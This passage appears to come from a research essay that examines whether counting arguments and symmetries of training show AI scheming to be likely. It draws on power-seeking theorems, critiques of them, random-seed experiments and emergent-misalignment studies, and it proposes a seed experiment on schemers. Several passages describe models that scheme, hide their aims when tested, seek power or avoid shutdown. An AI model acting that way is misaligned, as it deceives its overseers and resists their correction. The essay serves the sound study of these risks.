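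The general rule for a finite number of outcomes is that counting works inside an orbit but not between orbits. All the members of an orbit are equally likely, so

P(scheming) = Σ P(*O*) × *s*(*O*),

where the sum runs over the orbits *O*, and *s*(*O*) is the fraction of an orbit's members that are schemers. If every orbit contains one aligned model and nine schemers, *s*(*O*) is always 0.9 and the answer is 90%, however training divides its probability among the orbits. If every orbit is purely aligned or purely scheming, *s*(*O*) is always 0 or 1, and the answer depends entirely on the probabilities of the orbits, which symmetry doesn't determine.

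Training might well treat goals about paperclips and staples almost alike, since both are small metal office supplies, but a symmetry only among schemers wouldn't support the conclusion that schemers are likely. Adding a million more interchangeable goals wouldn't support it either. Training might give each new goal the same probability as the old ones, which would raise the total probability of scheming, or it might split the same total among more goals.

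### A theorem about retargetable decision-makers

The closest formal precedent for this kind of argument concerns a different sort of orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. It examines how the choice changes when the parameter's entries are rearranged. The orbit of a parameter is the set of all its rearrangements.

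Their main example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. The player's character can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The parameter is a utility function, which gives each ending a number, and the agent picks the ending with the highest number. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 have six arrangements:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Agent's choice |
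|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry turns both of the arrangements that favour death into arrangements that favour the cherry. The procedure is therefore simply retargetable from death to survival, meaning that one fixed permutation reverses the choice whenever the agent would choose death. So at least as many arrangements favour survival as favour death. The same swap doesn't always turn a choice of survival into a choice of death. For instance, it turns (0, 5, 10) into (5, 0, 10), and the agent still chooses the apple.

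Swapping the ghost with the apple also rescues the agent in both cases, and leads to two different arrangements. The procedure is therefore multiply retargetable, with *n* = 2. In general, multiple retargetability requires *n* permutations that meet three conditions. Each permutation must turn every parameter that favours the first set of outcomes into one that favours the second. The new parameters must be among those under consideration. And no two permutations can produce the same new parameter, even from different old ones.

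Under these conditions, by the theorem, at least *n* times as many parameters in every orbit favour the second set as favour the first. The proof is similar to that of the bound on P(*A*). Let *D* be the set of parameters in an orbit that favour death. Each permutation is reversible, so it carries *D* to a set of the same size, in which every parameter favours survival. These *n* sets don't overlap, so together they contain *n* times as many parameters as *D*. In the example, *D* has two members, and the two swaps produce the other four.

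The result doesn't require the agent to be good at getting what it wants. An agent that minimizes utility also dies in only two of the six arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that choose at random but favour higher utilities, and for agents that accept any outcome above a threshold. The theorem doesn't cover a "stubborn" procedure that always chooses the ghost, because changing the parameter never changes its choice.

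### What "most" means in the theorem

"Most" refers to a count of parameters within each orbit, excluding ties. Suppose an agent chooses at random among all endings worth at least 3. In the two arrangements where the ghost is worth 0, the agent always survives. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit both pass the threshold, so the agent dies half the time. Two arrangements favour survival, none favours death and four are ties, which satisfies the definition of "most".

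The theorem assumes nothing about how likely each parameter is, so its count alone doesn't give a probability. If all the rearrangements in an orbit are equally likely, the utility-maximizing agent survives with probability 2/3. But if a game designer chooses (10, 5, 0) with probability 99% and (0, 10, 5) with probability 1%, the agent dies 99% of the time, although four of the six arrangements still favour survival.

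The theorem also covers uncertain parameters, but "most" then means most rearrangements of the distribution over them. Rearranging the designer's distribution gives six versions, each with 99% of its probability on a different arrangement. Four of the six favour survival, but the designer uses only one. The same issue arises in the earlier *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which notes that what optimal agents tend to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about their rewards. Counting over rearrangements gives a result that holds for any prior, but the result is about most rearrangements of that prior, not the prior itself.

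### Why an orbit of rewards is not an orbit of training outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to training by treating the whole training process as the procedure. The parameter *θ* is the reward function, and *p*(*B* | *θ*) is the probability that training with that reward produces behaviour in the set *B*. They point out that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the trained model.

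Their examples come from Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. DQN, an older training method, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items can't redirect it. A better method might learn to stay for a key when keys earn more than swords, and to leave for a sword when the two rewards are swapped. They speculate that more capable methods will generally be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can learn many different tasks. They also speculate that different rewards would instil different goals, so most reward functions would eventually produce models that seek power.

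Even if that is right, it doesn't determine the probability of scheming for any particular reward. The probability *p* already includes the randomness of training, such as the seed, while the orbit consists of different values of *θ*. Suppose an orbit contains 100 reward functions, and training with 99 of them produces a power-seeker on every seed, while training with the last never does. The theorem's claim is true of this orbit, but if the developers train with the last reward function, the probability of a power-seeker is zero.

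The counting argument, by contrast, is about how many goals fit a fixed training signal. Rearranging the rewards changes that signal, and some arrangements would directly reward the model for seizing power. As with equivariant training, the counting argument depends on the corollary about runs on the same data, not the theorem about runs on different data.

### Rearranging only what training never covers

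Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to what the argument needs, because they keep the training signal fixed. They assume the agent learns a goal that assigns a reward to each state of its environment. Many such goals would lead to the same behaviour in training, and they call these training-compatible goals. Rearranging the rewards of states that never come up in training turns one compatible goal into another.

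The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose its goal gives shutdown a reward of 5 and some other state a reward of 1, and that the agent can revisit the other state often enough to collect three times its reward, after discounting for delay. Shutdown is worth 5 and the other state 3, so the agent may well shut down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 1 and the other state 15, so the agent carries on. If *n* states can serve as the other state, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on. With nine, that is 90%.

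To get from this share to a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random, with equal probability for every compatible goal. They state this openly as a simplification and list it among the assumptions they would like others to relax. But it is the very assumption that a symmetry of training would have to justify. (They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent cares enough about the distant future and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.)

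The assumption about probabilities would be reasonable in a toy model where the agent stores its goal as a table with a separate number for each state. The numbers start as independent draws from one distribution, and training changes only the entries for states the agent visits. Rearranging the unvisited entries is then an exact symmetry of training, and with nine suitable states, at least 90% of seeds would produce an agent that prefers to carry on. The same mechanism applies in the example where position 7 never came up in training, so its weight kept its initial value.

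Neural networks generally don't store goals this way. They use the same weights for many states, so what they learn in training affects how they treat new ones. Krakovna and Kramar give the example of an agent trained to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but one closely related to its training. If it had a separate random reward for every new position, it would have had no particular reason to run to the end.

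### Turner's change of mind

Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concluded from these theorems that, since most possible goals conflict with ours, a very intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". It also estimated that unaligned AI had about a 70% chance of wiping out humanity within fifty years, unless the field changed course.

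Turner later rejected this kind of reasoning as a case for scheming and described both theorem papers as irrelevant counting arguments. Turner came to think that counting arguments provide practically no evidence that ordinary pretraining followed by light fine-tuning on human feedback will produce schemers, mainly because, as Belrose and Pope argue, the same style of counting implies that networks will fail to generalize. Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to compare volumes of weight space, taking the architecture's symmetries into account. This view does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, which are closer to the models in Carlsmith's report.

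### Does having more bad options make bad values likelier?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a review of the power-seeking theorems. He argues that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave or which values it could easily have had. The review concentrates on the 2019 theorem, but Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to its successors.

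Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. Helping her has a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. One of the two ways to assign these values to the two acts favours robbery. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 possible assignments, 18 of which give the highest value to a crime. The share that favours crime rises from a half to three quarters, but the mere existence of more crimes doesn't make a person more likely to grow up wanting to commit one.

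A defender of the counting argument could fairly reply to the analogy that upbringing gives people plenty of feedback about robbery, while training may give a model none about what it would do with a real chance to escape. But missing feedback makes the alternatives equally likely only if training treats them alike in every other way, as it does with the separate entries in the table.

Thorstad also argues that capable models will understand morality well enough to avoid catastrophic goals, and cites GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer would also refuse. As Turner pointed out in the dissertation, an AI can know what people want without wanting to do it.

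Another objection comes from a thought experiment in which Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. So if such counts predicted behaviour, developers could make a dangerous agent harmless by adding enough of these states to its environment.

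One could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, and so would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it also undermines the original count, because if an agent values similar states similarly, we can't treat every rearrangement of its rewards as an equally serious possibility.

### What defenders can still say

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a more modest claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney considers an agent with a randomly generated utility function and explicitly assumes permutation invariance, which means that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. The assumption is meant to express ignorance of the agent's goals. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over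 outcomes. If one option offers every distribution that another offers, and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first.

Tarsney also proves that this assumption can't settle every choice. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent with utilities (0, 1, 1), which has one outcome to avoid, takes the first option because its expected utility is 1 rather than 4/5. An agent with utilities (1, 0, 0), which has one outcome to aim for, takes the second because its expected utility is 3/5 rather than 1/2.

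Rearranging the utilities doesn't change either agent's preference between the options. The two kinds of agent therefore belong to separate orbits, whose members prefer opposite options, and permutation invariance doesn't determine how likely each orbit is. Similarly, if training treats schemers alike but has no symmetry connecting them to aligned models, its symmetries don't determine how likely schemers are relative to aligned models.

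Some of Tarsney's results avoid the gap because they don't depend on symmetry. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other situation for every agent that maximizes expected utility. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But this applies to any goal that concerns only outcomes, including a benevolent one, so we can't use it to determine how likely schemers are relative to aligned models. An agent might also dislike seizing power regardless of the outcome. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about the agent's goals, such an aversion is as likely as an attraction. Training models to respect human control would give us a reason to treat the two differently. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

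*The Veto Variable* (2026) also tries to avoid relying on a distribution over goals. It uses premises about an agent's persistence to derive an incentive to avoid human override, but concedes that knowing an incentive's direction isn't enough to make a prediction without also knowing its size.

Defenders could also point out that the symmetries needn't be exact. Suppose there are *n* separate sets of schemers, and each is at least 1/*c* times as likely as the aligned set. Adding up the probabilities as before gives

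P(*A*) ≤ *c*/(*c* + *n*).

With nine sets and *c* = 3, the aligned share is at most 25%. With a thousand sets and *c* = 10, it is at most about 1%. A very large number of schemers could therefore make up for a moderate bias towards alignment, but the bias could be very large too. The hundred halvings in Carlsmith's invented example would raise *c* to 2^100, as large as the number of schemers, which would loosen the bound to 1/2. We therefore can't conclude from the number of schemers that the aligned share is small without an estimate of *c*, which has to come from evidence about how training works.

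## How close do real training runs come to treating different solutions alike?

An exact symmetry between aligned models and schemers would make *c*, the factor by which training favours the aligned set, equal to 1. But a single unusual example can break an exact symmetry of the data. If the data are nearly symmetric, one can still calculate a limit on how far the odds could move. If that limit is too loose to be useful, the only way to learn the odds is to train many models and count how many are aligned and how many are schemers.

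### What a near-symmetry guarantees

Suppose developers draw *N* training examples independently from a distribution *P*, and training is equivariant under a transformation *g*. Let *gP* be the distribution of the transformed examples. The total variation distance between *P* and *gP* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

*δ* = max over events *E* of |*P*(*E*) − *gP*(*E*)|.

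The distance *δ* is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. If one example in a thousand is of a kind that *gP* never produces, and the distributions otherwise match, *δ* is 0.001.

Let *S* be a set of functions and *TS* its transformed version. The bound on the difference between their probabilities takes four steps:

1. By equivariance, training on draws from *gP* produces a function in *TS* exactly as often as training on draws from *P* produces one in *S*.
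2. One can draw examples from *P* and *gP* in pairs, so that each member of a pair has the right distribution but the two differ with probability only *δ*. To do this, use the same example for both whenever it falls in the part that the distributions share.
3. All *N* pairs match with probability (1 − *δ*)^*N*, which is at least 1 − *Nδ*. When they all match, the two training sets are identical, and runs with the same seed produce the same function.
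4. So the probability of ending in *TS* differs by at most *Nδ* between training on *P* and training on *gP*.

Putting the first and last steps together gives

|P(*S*) − P(*TS*)| ≤ 1 − (1 − *δ*)^*N* ≤ *Nδ*,

where both probabilities now refer to training on *P*. If the initialization is only nearly symmetric too, its own total variation distance adds to the bound once.

With *δ* = 0.001 and 100 examples, the bound is 0.1. If 40% of runs produced aligned models and *g* turned those into schemers, at least 30% of runs would produce schemers. With a million examples, the bound is 1,000, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. *δ* would have to be one in ten million for the bound to be 0.1 again.

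Real datasets can be much less symmetric than that. If a classifier can tell two distributions apart with accuracy *a*, given equal numbers of examples from each, the distance *δ* between them is at least 2*a* − 1. The classifier that reached 86.9% on handwritten digits therefore puts the distance between the original and randomly rotated digits at 0.74 or more. A quarter of the rotated digits were upright by chance, so the average distance for the three nonzero rotations is at least 0.98. At that distance, the bound no longer constrains anything after two examples.

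### Why an empty bound does not prove a large difference

The bound is the worst case for a given *δ*, and it can be reached. In the two-cue example, where both inputs always equal the label, half the seeds follow each cue. Suppose each training example now has a 0.1% chance of being the input (1, −1) with label 1, which only the first cue gets right. Swapping the cues turns this into an example that never occurs, so *δ* is 0.001. A sample of 100 contains at least one such example 9.5% of the time. When it does, every seed follows the first cue if training runs until the loss is zero, and when it doesn't, the seeds split evenly. Overall, 54.8% of runs follow the first cue and 45.2% the second, a difference of exactly 1 − 0.999^100. With a million examples, about a thousand distinguish the cues, and practically every run follows the first.

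Suppose instead that there are no telling examples, but the first cue is always 0.1% larger than the second, so the inputs are (1.001, 1) and (−1.001, −1). Swapping the cues gives inputs that never occur in the data, so the distance *δ* is 1, the largest possible, and the bound becomes trivial after one example. Yet if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 49.7% of seeds produce a model that follows the second cue. When the first cue was twice as large as the second, *δ* was also 1, but only one seed in 2,500 produced such a model.

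Total variation measures how easily one could tell two distributions apart, not how much the difference matters to training. An empty bound is therefore compatible with any odds, from nearly equal to extremely unequal.

### Symmetric distributions and lopsided samples

The bound also averages over new draws of the data, whereas developers usually have one dataset. If examples that favour the first cue are as rare as examples that favour the second, the distribution is symmetric, and over many datasets networks learn each cue equally often. But if a dataset happens to contain one example that favours the first cue and none that favour the second, every seed trained on it learns the first cue.

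Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models*, calculate how much different kinds of randomness interfere with learning a symmetry. A diffusion model generates images or other data by starting from noise and gradually removing it. In the linear version, the network multiplies a noisy input by a matrix *W* to estimate the direction in which the data become more probable. If the true distribution is unchanged by every rotation, so is the ideal *W*. The symmetry error is the average squared difference between the learned *W* and its rotated versions.

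With unlimited data, only the random starting weights break the symmetry, and their contribution shrinks exponentially during training. With *N* samples in *D* dimensions, some of the error can be permanent. One source is that the samples happen to vary more in some directions than in others. Another is noise in the training target, which points back to the particular example the noisy input came from and is correct only on average.

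If training continues indefinitely without a penalty on the weights, and there are more samples than dimensions, only the target noise still contributes error. That error is proportional to *γ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* = *D*/*N*. In 100 dimensions this factor is about 0.11 for 1,000 samples, 1 for 200 and 10 for 110. If there are fewer samples than dimensions, all three sources leave permanent errors. With 50 samples in 100 dimensions, half of the initial error from the starting weights remains, because the samples carry no information about the other 50 directions. Vastola and Rajan also find that a symmetry confined to a few of the dimensions is slightly harder to learn.

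These formulas describe how lopsided a single trained network is, not the odds of getting one kind of network rather than another. They also assume normally distributed data, a linear model and one fixed level of noise. The sources of error affect the odds differently. The starting weights come from a distribution that is symmetric under rotation, so their effect points in a different direction for each seed and favours no direction overall. Errors from the training sample push every seed trained on it the same way, so training more seeds on the same data would not average them out.

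### One hundred copies of BERT

The classic experiment on random seeds is in McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of answers on average.

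A harder test contained sentence pairs that share the same words but differ in meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for instance, doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs of this kind, where guessing would score 50%, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies with the lowest scores had apparently learned that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, a shortcut that usually works on the training data. But the copies behaved fairly consistently on five of the test's six main categories.

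Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that such differences correspond to separate regions of weight space. They moved in a straight line from one fine-tuned model's weights to another's and measured the loss along the way. The loss stayed low within some groups of models but rose sharply between groups. On the sentence task, one group treated sentences as unordered bags of words, while another relied on syntax. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) points out that sorting the 100 copies of BERT by their scores on the harder test gives essentially the same groups as sorting them by these loss barriers.

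McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are "equally attractive to a low-bias learner". Their results suggest that training can reach several solutions with nearly the same score, but don't show that these solutions are equally attractive. That would require comparing how often training reaches each one.

### Seeds that learn different grammatical rules

Later experiments made the choice between two rules explicit. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). The rules differ on "My unicorn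 who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

No question in the training set distinguished the rules, and all models scored 100% on new questions of the same kind. The training set also included the task of copying statements. Qin and colleagues varied these statements and trained 50 models with different random seeds on each version. When no copied statement had a clause between its subject and verb, like the one in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. The models strongly favoured that rule when all the copied statements had such a clause.

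With certain mixtures of the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some models kept switching between rules during training, while those that settled scored close to 0% or 100% on the sentences that distinguish the rules. Stability also depended on how many sentence structures appeared among the copied statements. With fewer than five, models memorized the structures they had seen, and with at least 50 they reliably settled on one rule. Runs between those numbers were the most unstable.

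In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 80 seeds per setting. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, average accuracy on the distinguishing sentences jumped from near zero to about 80%. Individual seeds scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Since no seed can score above 100%, an average of about 80% means that at least roughly four-fifths of the seeds were in the upper group. Even when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some seeds learned the linear one.

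The number of layers also mattered. When 90% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, most three-layer networks scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and a few scored 0%.

These experiments are good evidence that two rules can fit the training data equally well without being equally likely to be learned. The questions fitted both rules equally well in every version, but the share of seeds that learned the hierarchical rule ranged from none to a large majority depending on the rest of the data. If training had a symmetry that exchanged the rules, the share would have been about half in every version. By analogy, even if no task in a training set separates an aligned model from a schemer, seemingly unrelated text in the set could still strongly favour one of them.

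### Larger models and earlier training

Because training a large language model from scratch 80 times is very expensive, Zhao, Qin and colleagues started with Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice questions, some runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's runs did so even at 10%.

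This split is between models that have learned a skill and models that haven't, not between two rules that fit the training data equally well. For example, in a grammar-learning experiment in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026), the share of valid sentence structures ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 in four pools of 24 seeds each. The suggested explanation is that many runs got stuck in poor local optima. An experimenter who wants to know which of two good solutions training produces more often has to exclude these failed runs.

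Restarting only the last layers also leaves most of the model's history fixed, and that history can influence how the model generalizes after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used Pythia, a family of open language models with ten public training runs that differ only in their seeds. The experimenters fine-tuned each model on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds of the 160-million-parameter model, and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the 410-million-parameter model. Training the worst of the smaller models to imitate a better one's internal signals raised its score to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control treatment.

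*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. The predictions first converged sharply, then diverged. Larger models slowly converged again late in training, while smaller ones never did, so seeds may matter less as models grow. But predictions converged faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones, and an average over ordinary text would barely show a difference in how two models respond to a rare chance of escape.

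### Narrow and general misalignment

Work on emergent misalignment comes closest to showing a competition between motives. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Such training data fits both a narrow solution, in which the model writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, and a general one, in which the model becomes broadly harmful and insecure code is one instance of that.

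In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds per model. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10. The insecure version was significantly more misaligned on both seeds for two models and on one seed for three. The other seven showed no significant effect on either seed.

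That makes seven of 24 runs, but two seeds per model are far too few to estimate any one model's probability of general misalignment. If one of two runs becomes misaligned, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The three mixed cases also don't clearly show that different seeds found different solutions. For Llama-3.1-70B, the scores differed by 2.06 points on one seed, which was significant, and by 0.99 on the other, which was not. Yet nearly the same difference, 1.02, was significant on one Qwen3-235B seed. A continuous range of severity may explain these results as well as two separate solutions do.

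The outcome also depended on when training stopped. In the seven affected runs, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before significant misalignment appeared. The narrow solution therefore often came first, and further training moved the model away from it. When the training data contained reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became broadly misaligned, and much earlier in training. This is partly because the test includes questions about harm and safety.

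Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which control the step size over time. They wanted a run that was less broadly misaligned at the same or lower training loss. They found no meaningful case, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested the models on more samples. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' earlier finding that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by its efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues varied schedules rather than seeds, so their experiment doesn't measure how often training reaches each solution. But it suggests that the two were not close to equally likely in that setting, even though the financial examples alone don't rule out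 the narrow one.

Small changes to the data can shift which solution training favors. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training examples, but not their content, changed how strongly misalignment spread. It also questions whether general misalignment is a single solution, since models trained on different kinds of data can become misaligned through quite different internal changes. In one test, a model trained on other data became more misaligned when the internal direction associated with insecure code was removed.

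These models are relevant to scheming because they show that training on a narrow set of examples can favour a broad change in behaviour. The strength of this preference has to be measured for each model and dataset. None of the models is known to be a schemer. They volunteer harmful answers, while a schemer would hide its aims.

### What a spread of outcomes can establish

Suppose training runs that differ only in their seeds all fit the training data well but follow different rules on new inputs. Then the data and everything else the runs share don't determine which rule a run learns. This doesn't show that the rules are equally likely, because it would be true whether the runs split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5 between two rules.

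Extreme sensitivity to the starting weights doesn't imply that different solutions are equally likely either. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained about 500,000 networks and found settings in which arbitrarily small changes to the starting weights altered the outcome. In their main example, pairs of runs that differed at the start only in the last bit of a stored weight ended with different sets of inactive neurons 47.7% of the time. Making the starting weights still more similar did not lower this rate. The networks' predictions differed much less, on about 2.9% of inputs.

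Ly and Gong propose that the starting points for different outcomes are so finely mixed that every start leading to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different one. If so, inspecting the starting weights with limited precision can't reveal where a run will end. But even with such fine mixing, 99% of starts could lead to the same outcome, so finding the odds requires counting how many starts lead to each.

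The number of seeds needs to be large. An even split among 80 seeds has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take about 9,600 seeds. Finding no schemers among 100 seeds would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks that generalize long after memorizing their training data, found that three effects that seemed clear in single runs, including one from the type of processor, disappeared with ten or more seeds.

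Even a precise 50–50 split would be only indirect evidence of a symmetry, because unrelated influences can happen to balance. A better test is to change something that should not matter if the symmetry holds, and see whether the split stays the same.

### A seed experiment on scheming

No published experiment appears to have measured how often different seeds produce schemers under the same training. The grammar experiments suggest a design.

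The experimenters would fix the data, architecture, loss and optimizer, and train a few hundred models that differ only in their seeds. The seeds should vary from the start of training, since the Pythia results show that early differences can affect what a model learns from fine-tuning. The training tasks would reward behaviour that both an aligned model and a schemer would show. The training text would contain enough information for a model to work out that it is in training and that good behaviour could lead to more freedom later. Before testing for scheming, the experimenters would exclude runs that failed to learn the tasks, using a rule they fixed in advance.

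Scheming is harder to test for. In the grammar task, one new sentence reveals which rule a model learned, but a capable schemer behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The experimenters could deliberately train some models to scheme for a known goal and check how many the test catches. If it catches 60% of these known schemers and never flags an aligned model, then finding 12 schemers among 200 ordinary runs would suggest that about 20 of them, or 10%, produced schemers. This correction assumes that deliberately trained schemers are as hard to catch as those that arise on their own, which may well be false.

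A single frequency would show how common scheming is in that set-up, but it wouldn't test the counting argument. To test it, the experimenters would have to vary the number of available scheming goals. They might train one group of models on text that describes a single invented long-term goal, and another on text that describes nine such goals in equivalent ways. Suppose the aligned goal is *c* times as likely as each scheming goal, however many there are. The aligned share would then be *c*/(*c* + 1) in the first group and *c*/(*c* + 9) in the second. If *c* is 1, as an exact symmetry would require, the share falls from 50% to 10%. If *c* is 9, it falls from 90% to 50%. But if the nine goals divide the probability that the single goal had, the share doesn't change. With 200 seeds in each group, the experimenters could easily distinguish these possibilities.

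The experimenters could also swap the roles of the goals, so that the developers reward the former scheming goal, or change how often each goal appears in the text. If the odds moved as much as they did in the grammar experiments, that would be evidence against a symmetry and would suggest what determines *c*.

The cost of repeated training runs is a serious obstacle. The ten public runs of each Pythia model would be too few even if those models could scheme. If 10% of seeds produced schemers, ten runs would contain none about 35% of the time. Models small enough to train hundreds of times may not be able to plan around their own training, and the odds of reaching each solution could change with scale, as they did when the grammar networks went from three layers to six. Repeating only the later part of a larger model's training would cost less, but it would measure the odds for only one history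 of earlier training.
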